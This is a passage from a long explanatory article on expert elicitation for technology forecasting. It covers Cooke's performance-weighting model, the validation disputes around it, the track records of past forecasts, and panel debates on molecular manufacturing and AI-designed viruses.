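The **calibration score** is the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least R. The degrees of freedom number 3 because the four shares must add up to 1, so the first three determine the fourth. The score is how often luck alone would produce a mismatch at least this large if the expert were perfectly calibrated. Colson and Cooke prefer the name "statistical accuracy", because engineers tend to think that calibrating experts means adjusting their answers. With 20 seed questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

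| True values in each bin | What the pattern suggests | R | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | Exactly the expected pattern | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | Ranges perhaps slightly too narrow | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | Ranges perhaps too wide | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| 1, 14, 4, 1 | Medians perhaps too high | 5.9 | 0.12 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | Ranges far too narrow | 20.4 | 0.00014 |

An expert could earn a good calibration score with ranges that are too wide to be useful, so the model also has an **information score**, which rewards concentrated distributions. For each question, the organiser takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, if it is known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. A flat distribution over this interval, or over its logarithms, serves as the background. If the background puts shares r₁ to r₄ of its probability in the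 expert's four bins, the information for that question is

p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄).

The information score is the average over all questions. Suppose the background for a reaction's yield runs evenly from 5% to 65%. A chemist who gives percentiles of 23%, 35% and 47% scores 0.55. A colleague who gives 29%, 35% and 41% has a range half as wide and scores 1.15, about twice as much. The true yield doesn't affect either score, so anyone can get a high information score by giving very narrow ranges.

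The **weight** is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff α:

weight = calibration × information, if calibration ≥ α; otherwise 0.

The organiser then divides each weight by the total, so that they add up to 1, and averages the experts' distributions using these weights. Here is an invented panel with a cutoff of 0.05:

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Final weight |
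|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 83% |
| B | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 17% |
| C | 0.00014 | 1.15 | 0.00016 | 0% |

Expert C has the narrowest ranges but would get only 0.04% of the weight even without a cutoff. This is typical, because calibration scores within a panel often differ by a factor of ten thousand or more, while information scores differ much less. Information scores therefore mainly affect the relative weights of experts who are about equally well calibrated.

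The cutoff helps ensure that experts can maximise their expected score in the long run only by stating what they really believe, according to *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a technical appendix based on Cooke's courses. The theory doesn't specify a value for the cutoff, α, so the organiser tries different values, scores each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the one with the highest product. In the example, a cutoff above 0.24 would leave only A, so the organiser would check whether A does better alone or with B. An expert with zero weight isn't necessarily a poor one, since others on the panel may already cover what they know.

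Luck strongly affects these weights. A perfectly calibrated expert's score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Two perfectly calibrated chemists with equally narrow ranges might therefore score 0.9 and 0.1, giving one nine times as much weight as the other.

### Do performance weights work?

Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when tested on the same seed questions used to set them. This test favours performance weights because they are based on how well the experts answered those questions. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen tested whether the advantage would hold on other questions. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance.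 Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng repeated the test on more studies and found a significant advantage with 28 studies but none with 40.

Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight, so the combined chance of tails is 50%. Removing one tail makes the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, which lowers the combined chance of the missing tail to 32%. The same happens in reverse when a head is removed, so the test always shifts weight towards the expert who gave the missing result the lower chance. Colson and Cooke also report large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's scores and those from the standard software.

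Colson and Cooke instead used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights, and they averaged the results over all 45. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights doing better in at least that many would be about 1 in 1,000. Cooke and colleagues later added 16 studies, bringing the total to 42 of 49, for which the same chance would be about 1 in 5 million.

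This is strong evidence that performance weights usually get a better score, but that score is the product of calibration and information, and the method is designed to maximise it. On the test questions, performance weights had a lower average calibration score than equal weights (0.43 against 0.54). Their advantage came from higher information scores, which means narrower ranges. Narrower ranges may suit a planner who wants a precise estimate, but one who worries mainly about a dangerous technology arriving early may prefer the wider ranges from equal weights.

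Clemen suggested a different measure, the distance between the combined median and the truth. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues applied it to older studies and found that the median from performance weights was closer in 74% of test predictions. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.46 times that of the median from an equally weighted combination of their distributions, and 1.65 times that of the median from a performance-weighted one. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining whole distributions. Switching from equal to performance weights reduced the typical error by about another 12%, and this comparison appears to use the same questions that set the weights.

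The weights can also be unstable. The 2018 ice-sheet study had 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from different sets of 13, they gave weight to 8 of the 20 experts at least once. For 7 of those 8, the weight ranged from zero to 100% of the total, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general but not the particular weights in any one study.

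Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe object that lasting differences between experts are too hard to measure to serve as a basis for weights. Cooke and colleagues tested this by creating panels of artificial experts, whose answer to each seed question came from a real panel member picked at random for that question. They did this 1,000 times for each study. If differences between experts were only noise, the real panel's average calibration score should have been in the top 5% of the artificial panels' scores in about 2 or 3 of the 49 studies, but this happened in 20. They estimate that the differences may be mere noise in about a fifth of the panels.

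Cooke developed the method and co-wrote both of the large validation studies, so an independent replication would be valuable. Until there is one, organisers should publish the results with both equal weights and performance weights. The dispute doesn't matter for a given decision if the two sets of results agree, but if they differ, readers should know how much of the result depends on a dozen or so seed questions.

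### Seed questions for things nobody has built

Nobody can ask a seed question about how long it took to build the last molecular assembler. But the steps of a future technology often resemble experiments that someone has already finished and not yet published. Cooke and colleagues recommend starting with the impractical experiment that would answer the real question, then looking for similar experiments or measurements that exist. This takes someone who knows the field well. Possible seed questions for a panel on synthetic cells or nanotechnology might look like this:

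| What the panel must judge | A possible seed question |
|---|---|
| How reliably a probe tip could place carbon atoms | In a laboratory's latest unpublished run of 500 attempts to move single atoms, how many succeeded? |
| How many attempts a synthetic ribosome would take | How many attempts did a partner laboratory need to assemble a smaller complex of RNA and protein? |
| How fast automated laboratories could work | How many hours did an automated laboratory take to complete a planned series of 200 reactions? |
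| How much AI would speed up the design work | In a trial that is about to be published, how much faster did chemists with an AI system finish a synthesis plan? |

The answers to all four questions are quantities. Yes-or-no questions are less useful because it takes many more of them to measure an expert's skill. Even if an expert is right to give each of ten events an 80% chance, there is a 12% chance that six or fewer will happen. An organiser who wants to weight experts by performance should therefore ask how many months a step will take rather than whether it will be finished by a certain date.

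It is unclear whether experts who do well on such questions also judge the technology itself well. The validation studies mostly use some seed questions to predict performance on others from the same study. They show that a volcanologist who does well on one set of questions about volcanoes tends to do well on another. A chemist who predicts reaction yields well may understand chemistry deeply, or may just know the routine results of a particular laboratory, which would be little help in foreseeing an obstacle that no one has met.

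An organiser could test this with some seed questions close to the experts' everyday work and others further from it. For the close questions, experts could predict next month's yields. For the others, they could read an unnamed description of a little-known development project as it stood in 2010 and estimate how many years it took to reach a working prototype. If the same experts do well on both, there is some reason to trust their judgement about the more distant future. If their rankings on the two sets are unrelated, equal weights are safer than weights based on the yield questions.

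Without suitable seed questions, organisers can look for other signs of good judgement. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, tried weighting people by signs such as the quality of their reasoning, their engagement and their willingness to change their minds. Most of these methods did better than the plain mean or median on three sets of forecasts, but most performed very similarly to one another.

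### When a panel splits

Sometimes the estimates form two clusters, and no single number represents both. Suppose half of a panel expects a technology to take 2 years and half expects 40. The average is 21 years, which nobody on the panel expects. A government that relied on it would prepare far too late if the technology took 2 years, and might introduce controls nearly 20 years too early if it took 40.

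The organiser should first find out why the panel is split. If one group misread the question or assumed different laboratory equipment, the organiser should clarify the question and ask everyone again. If the split remains, it may come down to one disputed fact. Imagine that optimists and sceptics disagree about whether a certain carbon-placing reaction works reliably:

| | Chance the reaction works | Chance of an assembler if it does | Chance of an assembler if it doesn't | Overall chance |
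|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 90% | 80% | 10% | 73% |
| Sceptics | 5% | 70% | 2% | 5% |

With equal weights, the two groups' estimates average 39%. But the groups nearly agree on the chance of success if the reaction works and if it doesn't. The organiser can report those two chances, about 75% and 6%, and say that the panel is deeply divided about whether the reaction works. A sponsor who reads this can fund an experiment on the reaction, an option they would not have seen from the 39% average alone.

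If someone has to decide before the disputed fact can be settled, averaging the probabilities is still a reasonable way to weigh the downsides of acting against those of waiting. The organiser should then publish both clusters next to the average and show the full distribution with its two peaks. If the groups disagree about dates, the organiser shouldn't average their medians or percentiles, because the result would fall between the groups, where neither expects the answer to be.

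## How earlier technology forecasts turned out

Organisers can check experts' answers to seed questions within months, but a panel on molecular assemblers might have to look ten or twenty years ahead. Evidence about the accuracy of such long-range forecasts has to come from ones made decades ago. Researchers have checked several large collections of old forecasts to see how many came true. The hit rates they report range from 14% to 76%, partly because they counted in different ways.

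### RAND's forecasts of 1964

A year after RAND staff published their experiment on bomb estimates, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used Delphi to forecast up to 50 years ahead in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND employees or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. For each scientific breakthrough, experts spread probabilities over several periods, and the organisers worked out the year by which each expert gave it a 50% chance.

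Some forecast dates changed a lot during the study. The median forecast for widespread use of drugs that change personality went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. The organisers had reworded the item and the panel's membership had changed, so the 67-year shift may have had little to do with better arguments.

*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) looks back at the study for RAND. Oral contraceptives, artificial organs and automatic translation have all arrived, but nobody has learned to control gravity or stop ageing. The population forecast was much too low. It put the world at 8 billion people by 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion in 2020. The panel had expected considerably slower growth than past trends implied.

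Bauman doesn't give a hit rate, and it would be hard to calculate one. The middle half of the science panel expected reliable weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) cites this as a forecast too vague to score, because nobody specified how accurate a "reliable" forecast had to be. Muehlhauser was looking for evidence to guide a grant-maker's own forecasts, and found that the people who ran even the best-known long-range studies had apparently never checked how accurate their forecasts were.

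Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* describes a 1969 Delphi study whose contributors reviewed their forecasts some years later. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### Japan's national surveys

Since 1971 the Japanese government has asked experts about every five years which developments to expect over the next 30 years. The first five surveys covered between 644 and 1,149 topics each, and drew between about 1,300 and 2,500 responses. In 2009, twelve expert panels judged whether each topic had come true fully, partly or not at all. About 70% had come true at least partly, according to Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*

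Most of that 70% is partial credit. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results roughly 20 years after each survey:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

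The share of fully realised topics fell with every survey. Later surveys included more fundamental science, which may have made the topics harder, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the experts got worse at forecasting.

The figures for 1971 may also be too high. NISTEP, the Japanese science policy institute that took over the surveys, assessed only 530 of that year's 644 topics. These were apparently all the topics due before 1991, plus later ones that had already come true. Leaving out the later topics that hadn't come true would raise the hit rate.

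The 2009 panels didn't compare predicted years with actual ones, but Yokoo's examples include forecasts that were too early and others that were too late. In 1977, experts expected that by 1993 there would be a practical way to stop cancer from spreading. In 1992 they expected it around 2007 to 2011, and in the 2009 survey they moved the date to 2023. Experts surveyed just before Dolly the cloned sheep was announced in February 1997 didn't expect anyone to clone livestock from body cells until 2015.

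Like Dolly, other advances in biology came sooner than experts expected. In the 1992 survey, experts expected 46 life-science topics to be realised after 2010, but the panels judged that 29 of them had come true at least partly by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics arrived early. The panels were sometimes generous, though. They gave partial credit for technology to synthesise artificial cells, which experts had forecast for 2019, although even SpudCell, in 2026, needed ribosomes from a bacterium.

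About 30% of the unrealised topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys failed because people found another way to do the same job. Experts had expected, for example, that people would widely use optical memory cards for digital books, but digital books arrived without the cards. An organiser who cares about what a technology can do should therefore define the function and leave the mechanism open.

### Reviews of military and general forecasts

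In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate these forecasts on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" The experts judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. About 80% of those on computers and communication were accurate, compared with no more than half in any other field. The experts rated the business use of computers among the best forecasts and human hibernation among the worst.

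Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers other readings of this remark but concludes that they expected about that share to come true, which would mean they were hugely overconfident.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a better record. It covers 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020, drawn from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the outcomes. At least four scored each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76. A technology counted as real if a complete system had passed its tests,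 was on sale or was in use anywhere in the world, even experimentally. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti generally adopted the prevailing view but gave special consideration to those who knew the field best.

Forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Chance would rarely produce such a gap. But some of the low scores for weapons were unavoidable, because the forecasters contradicted each other. One predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another predicted that no ground or air platform would have one. They disagreed about laser weapons in the same way. These were four of only nine forecasts about weapons fired at visible targets, the category with the lowest average, 0.50.

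*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) describes the accuracy of these forecasts as "76% or better", depending on how accuracy is defined. In the original study, the figure rose to 89% if a forecast only had to point to a promising area of research that was still active. That standard is too lenient for judging feasibility, since a field can stay active and promising for decades without producing the technology.

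*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a much stricter test. A forecast succeeded only if it missed the date of the event by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. By this test, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as a success | Hit rate |
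|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list, 1967 | 33 | Good average rating from eight judges | About 45% |
| Japan's first five surveys | Up to 30 | At least partly realised by 2009 | About 70% |
| Military technology, 1991–2000 | 20–30 | Exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| General technology, short and medium term | 1–10 | Happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| General technology, long term | 11 or more | Happened close to the predicted year | 14% |

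Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on the test. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a certain drone would exist in 2020, and a company built it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as entirely true, because the drone existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because it was off by 15 years and they would allow an error of only 7.5. A panel could therefore be quite good at judging whether a technology will appear and still be poor at predicting when.

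Fye and colleagues compared forecasting methods and found that expert forecasts had the highest share that eventually came true, while quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation were better at predicting when events would happen.

### Energy costs

Cost forecasts are easier to score than forecasts of inventions because people record costs every year. In late 2015, Ryan Wiser and colleagues asked 163 wind-power specialists how the cost of electricity from new wind farms would change. The median specialist expected it to be 24–30% lower in 2030 than in 2014, depending on the type of wind farm, and 35–41% lower in 2050. Over the next five years, costs fell far faster than the specialists had expected. When the team surveyed 140 specialists in 2020, the new forecasts of the cost in 2050 were about half those from 2015.

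Simple trend models offer an alternative to asking experts. One kind assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another, known as Wright's law, assumes that it falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. Analysts can also calculate a range from the way costs have fluctuated. If σ is the typical yearly deviation from the trend in the logarithm of cost, and the analyst has measured m yearly changes, the typical error of a forecast τ years ahead is

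σ × √(τ + τ²/m).

The first term under the root covers future fluctuations, which accumulate over τ years. The second covers possible error in the analyst's estimate of the trend, which matters more with every year of the forecast. Suppose a product has become about 10% cheaper per year for 20 years, with σ = 0.15. The central forecast for ten years from now is 35% of today's cost, and the 90% range runs from 13% to 91%, which is wider than most experts would give for a product they know well.

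In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues tested expert forecasts and trend models against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. They gave the models only the data available in earlier years. Actual costs fell outside the experts' ranges much more often than outside the models' ranges, and the models' medians were closer. But both approaches underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. The researchers suggest that government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither the old trends nor the experts had captured.

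An organiser can use this result only where a trend exists. Molecular assemblers have no price history, and even a long price history doesn't guarantee that prices will fall. Coal, for example, costs about as much after inflation as it did in the 19th century. But a project to build a new technology would also need things with long price records, such as computer chips, robots and synthetic DNA. An organiser could extrapolate their costs and save the experts' time for steps that nobody has taken.

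### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores for the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance.

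Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
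| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and experts 60 times as much.

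The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both areas, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Readers might have concluded that specialists forecast better if the tournament had asked only about AI, or that they forecast worse if it had asked only about climate technology.

Individual forecasters in both groups beat educated members of the public by a wide margin, but they didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, though a rule that always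 predicts no change will miss every breakthrough.

The tournament also showed that accurate short-term forecasters don't agree about the long term. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100 were close to zero. An organiser therefore can't settle a dispute about the distant future by checking which side was more accurate over three years.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts

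In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers. If the experts' probability rises steadily between 2030 and 2040, it reaches 50% in about 2037.

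By November 2026, about 14 months after the survey closed, there was an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

A single surprise favours the experts who gave higher probabilities, though it doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated. A quarter of them had given a probability of at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter had given 10% or less. Someone who had considered a 50% forecaster and a 10% forecaster equally credible should now favour the first by five to one, at least on questions of this kind.

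Many sceptics doubted that current AI could produce deep new concepts, and pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution is about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, very close to the experts' medians. The experts may not have calculated it this way, but their forecasts for those years are much like what one would predict if AI changed little. Many optimists relied on the steady improvement in AI's mathematical results, which proved a better guide. But they also frequently cited a Google DeepMind project on the Navier–Stokes equations, a different Millennium problem, so some of them may have been right partly for the wrong reason.

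Some low answers may have reflected the prize rules rather than doubts about AI's abilities. The rules require at least two years between publication and award, and many sceptics thought this made a positive result by 2027 or even 2030 almost impossible. Anyone who took the question to be about the prize could have expected a proof in 2026 and still given a low probability for 2027.

The same survey included a question about drug discovery, which depends much more on the physical world. The median expert expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 1.6% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2027 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters expected 45% in 2040. AI's better-than-expected progress in mathematics is not enough reason to raise these forecasts, because patients still have to take a drug for months or years before anyone knows whether it works.

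### Hindsight, vague wording and survival

Assessors who know what happened may read it into a forecast that meant something else. The early Japanese surveys never mentioned the Internet, but they included topics such as worldwide reservation systems and direct access to foreign databanks. Yokoo reasonably counts these as realised, though the respondents in 1971 may have imagined something quite different from a public network that billions of people use. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that their assessors often had to guess what a forecaster had meant, and may have guessed differently from one another.

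Cleaning up the wording causes other problems. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to assess and removed qualifications from the rest, so "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available by 2020". This made some cautious forecasters look more confident than they were. It also made calibration impossible to measure, because it removed the few probabilities that the original forecasts included.

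A hit rate also depends on how hard the questions were. A forecaster could get nearly everything right by making only safe predictions, such as that computers will get faster. Muehlhauser points out that most long-range studies have no baseline, such as a contemporary poll or a trend forecast. Without one, the 76% hit rate for military technology could reflect either foresight or many easy predictions.

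People also remember successful forecasts, such as those of Tsiolkovsky and Clarke, better than failed ones. Suppose 1,000 writers each make ten predictions, each with a 30% chance of coming true. One or two writers will get at least eight right by luck, and later generations may call them visionaries. In 2014 newspapers praised Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions of life 50 years later, but Kott and Perconti know of no quantitative check of their accuracy.

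None of the retrospective hit rates account for technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a far more profound limitation than the problems with assessment. For a government worried about dangerous technologies, failing to predict one weapon could be worse than predicting ten that never appear.

### Whether the errors run one way

One could conclude that experts predict advances in computing and mass-produced goods too late, and advances in complex physical systems too early. The AI benchmarks, the Riemann hypothesis and the falling cost of wind power support the first claim. Biologists also expected AI to match virologists on a written troubleshooting test years later than it did. The high hit rates for computing in the older studies are consistent with the first claim too. A forecast that something will exist by 2020 counts as correct if it arrives in 2005, so an expert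 who always predicts computing advances too late can still have an excellent record on such questions.

Hydrogen, carbon capture and the repeatedly postponed cancer treatments support the second half. Nuclear fusion is perhaps the best-known example. The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power Program Plan* (1976) aimed for a demonstration reactor in 1998. Another official plan, from the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (1990), called for at least one operating demonstration power plant by 2025. The target had moved from 22 years away to 35, and no such plant exists yet. But the 1998 date assumed a programme costing about $15 billion in 1978 dollars, and the US government spent far less. Because the forecast was conditional on that programme, it can't count as a simple failure.

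This rule has important exceptions. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time required as to underestimate it. Japanese experts often expected advances in the life sciences to take longer than they did, even though researchers in that field have to work with living cells and patients. Wind turbines are very large, yet their costs fell faster than specialists expected. Hydrogen is an exception in a different way, because its cost stayed high even though factories can mass-produce the electrolysers that split water.

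How often people can build a technology and learn from the result may explain more than whether the technology is physical. A factory that makes millions of solar panels a year can test small improvements every week, while the designers of a fusion plant may wait ten years to see whether one works. Meng and colleagues found a related difference in forecasts for 2030, which can't yet be checked. Trend models tended to predict lower costs than experts did for technologies made of many small, identical units, and higher costs for less modular ones.

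Organisers therefore shouldn't correct every date a panel gives by the same factor. For a synthetic cell, they could ask how many times a year a laboratory can repeat each step. They could then check how the experts' past forecasts turned out for steps with a similar pace, leaving out any delays that the assumed AI would remove.

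## What scientific panels have concluded about feasibility

Governments that want to know whether a technology is feasible usually ask a committee of scientists to read the evidence, discuss it and write a report. They seldom ask for scored probabilities. Scientists have judged molecular manufacturing, AI-designed viruses and mirror bacteria mostly through such committees or by arguing in journals. Their reports give far more reasons than a percentage could, but it is often hard to tell how sure anyone was. Scientists who seem to contradict each other have often answered different questions.

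### Molecular manufacturing

In a 1981 paper, Drexler proposed using molecular machines to build things, and his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made the idea famous. The book describes assemblers, machines that would bring reactive molecules together in chosen positions and could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. Some would copy themselves, and AI would speed up their design. Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) gave calculations for a narrower range of products, mainly stiff structures similar to diamond.

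Early timelines were short. In 1995 the magazine Wired asked five researchers when the first molecular assembler would exist, and their answers ranged from 2000 to 2025. Drexler said 2015. The earliest date came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize the next year for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules and later became the best-known critic of assemblers. He may have had a more modest machine in mind in 1995, as his date alone isn't enough to tell what he expected to exist by then.

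Smalley set out the main objections in Scientific American in 2001. In a typical reaction, 5 to 15 atoms move around one another in a space about a nanometre wide. A machine that controlled all of them would need many fingers, and fingers made of atoms are too thick to fit. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which some atoms would bond to the finger and could not be released. He considered both problems fundamental limits set by physics rather than engineering difficulties.

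The article also explains why self-copying mattered so much in the dispute. An assembler that placed a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to place the 6 × 10²³ atoms that about 30 grams of a material can contain. Making useful quantities would therefore take enormous numbers of assemblers, and the obvious way to get them is to have assemblers build more assemblers.

Drexler and several colleagues replied that their designs had no such fingers. A tool would hold a reactive molecule and press it against the right spot on the product, and ordinary chemical forces would complete the reaction. A ribosome already builds proteins by bringing amino acids together without gripping every atom.

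Smalley and Drexler continued the argument in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that enzymes work in water and that such chemistry can't make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that the proposed factories would use only machines that hold molecules in position, without enzymes or water. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react in the intended way.

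Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was a good one against a machine that picks up atoms one by one, but Drexler wasn't proposing that machine. The ribosome showed that molecular machines can build to a plan, but it was much weaker support for Drexler's own designs because it works in water and makes only one family of products. Neither argument showed whether dry, positioned reactions could build diamond-like parts reliably.

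Two panels looked at the question soon afterwards. In 2004 a working group of Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that it had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-replicating mechanical nanomachines were possible. Hardly anyone had tried the experiments, so the lack of published evidence did not show that such machines were impossible.

The other panel, a committee of the US National Research Council, published its report, *A Matter of Size*, in 2006. Congress had asked whether "molecular self-assembly" could be used to manufacture materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as soap molecules do in the skin of a bubble, whereas Drexler wanted machines to arrange them. The committee considered both approaches. It judged that self-assembly could make simple materials and devices but was unlikely to produce complex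 objects by itself. It accepted that people could calculate how Drexler's systems would perform in theory, but said that the reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies of real systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee recommended funding researchers who could connect the theory to experimental demonstrations.

The committee didn't conclude that the idea was either feasible or impossible, so both supporters and critics could cite its answer. The answer was still useful because the committee identified the quantities that someone would have to measure.

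Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, moves single atoms with scanning probe microscopes. In a long exchange of letters in 2004 and 2005 with Chris Phoenix, an advocate of molecular manufacturing, he asked for one specific structure on one specific surface, with every step worked out. Moriarty wanted this detail because surface atoms can rearrange themselves and the microscope's tip can change shape during the work. He didn't argue that physics forbids molecular manufacturing.

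Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had worked on Drexler's proposals for years, later published calculations for a set of nine molecular tools for building diamond. In 2008 a British research council gave Moriarty a five-year grant to test such ideas. His group's best-known result, reported in 2011, was using mechanical force alone to flip pairs of silicon atoms between two positions, at a few degrees above absolute zero. When titotal questioned Moriarty for an essay in 2023, the group had not built anything out of diamond, and most of the work on diamond tools was still simulation.

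The people in this dispute gave four answers that are quite compatible:

| Who | Question they answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smalley | Can tiny fingers pick up and place any atom? | No |
| Drexler | Does physics allow machines that build by guiding chosen reactions? | Yes |
| National Research Council | Can anyone reliably predict how well such machines would work? | Not in 2006 |
| Moriarty | Has anyone demonstrated the steps on a real diamond surface? | Not by 2023 |

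None of these answers includes an estimate of how long a million AI chemists would take, but they suggest where AI would help most. It could probably supply the detailed reaction sequences that Moriarty asked for much faster than people could, but somebody would still have to prepare a clean surface and test whether the sequences work.

### AI-designed viruses

In the dispute about assemblers, experiments have been scarce for decades. A committee of the US National Academies had the opposite problem, because researchers reported a relevant experiment six months after its report appeared. A US executive order on AI had drawn attention to biological risks, and the committee had to assess what AI tools trained on biological data add to what people could already do. General-purpose chatbots were outside its remit. Its findings, in the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025),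 differ with the complexity of the thing to be designed:

| Task | Finding in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Design toxins and other single molecules | Available tools can do this, but the harm would probably be local |
| Make an existing pathogen more virulent | Tools may model some specific features, but poor data and biological complexity limit them |
| Design a virus *de novo*, or from scratch | No available tool can do this, and no suitable training data are known to exist |

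The committee reasoned that AlphaFold could learn to predict protein structures because laboratories had spent decades measuring about 200,000 of them. A virus's ability to spread or cause disease is much harder to measure and depends on many parts of the virus and its host acting together. Scientists have deposited more than 15 million genome sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but they have measured properties such as immune evasion for only a small fraction of them. The committee also expected AI to help much more with design than with building and testing, which it considered a bottleneck regardless of what the AI could do.

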